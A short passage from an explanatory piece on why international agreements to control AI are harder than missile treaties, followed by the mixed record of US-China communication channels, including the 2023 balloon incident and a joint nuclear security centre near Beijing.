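AI is also a harder case for such agreements than missiles, because it has civilian customers, can be copied quickly, and can help design its successors. The same AI chip may serve a hospital and a forbidden training run on the same day. People also tend to remember signed treaties better than failed talks, so the famous examples make agreement look easier than it was.

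Communication channels have a mixed record as well. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries had also opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a non-profit working on nuclear and other catastrophic threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there, though experts from both countries met at the centre again in July 2026.
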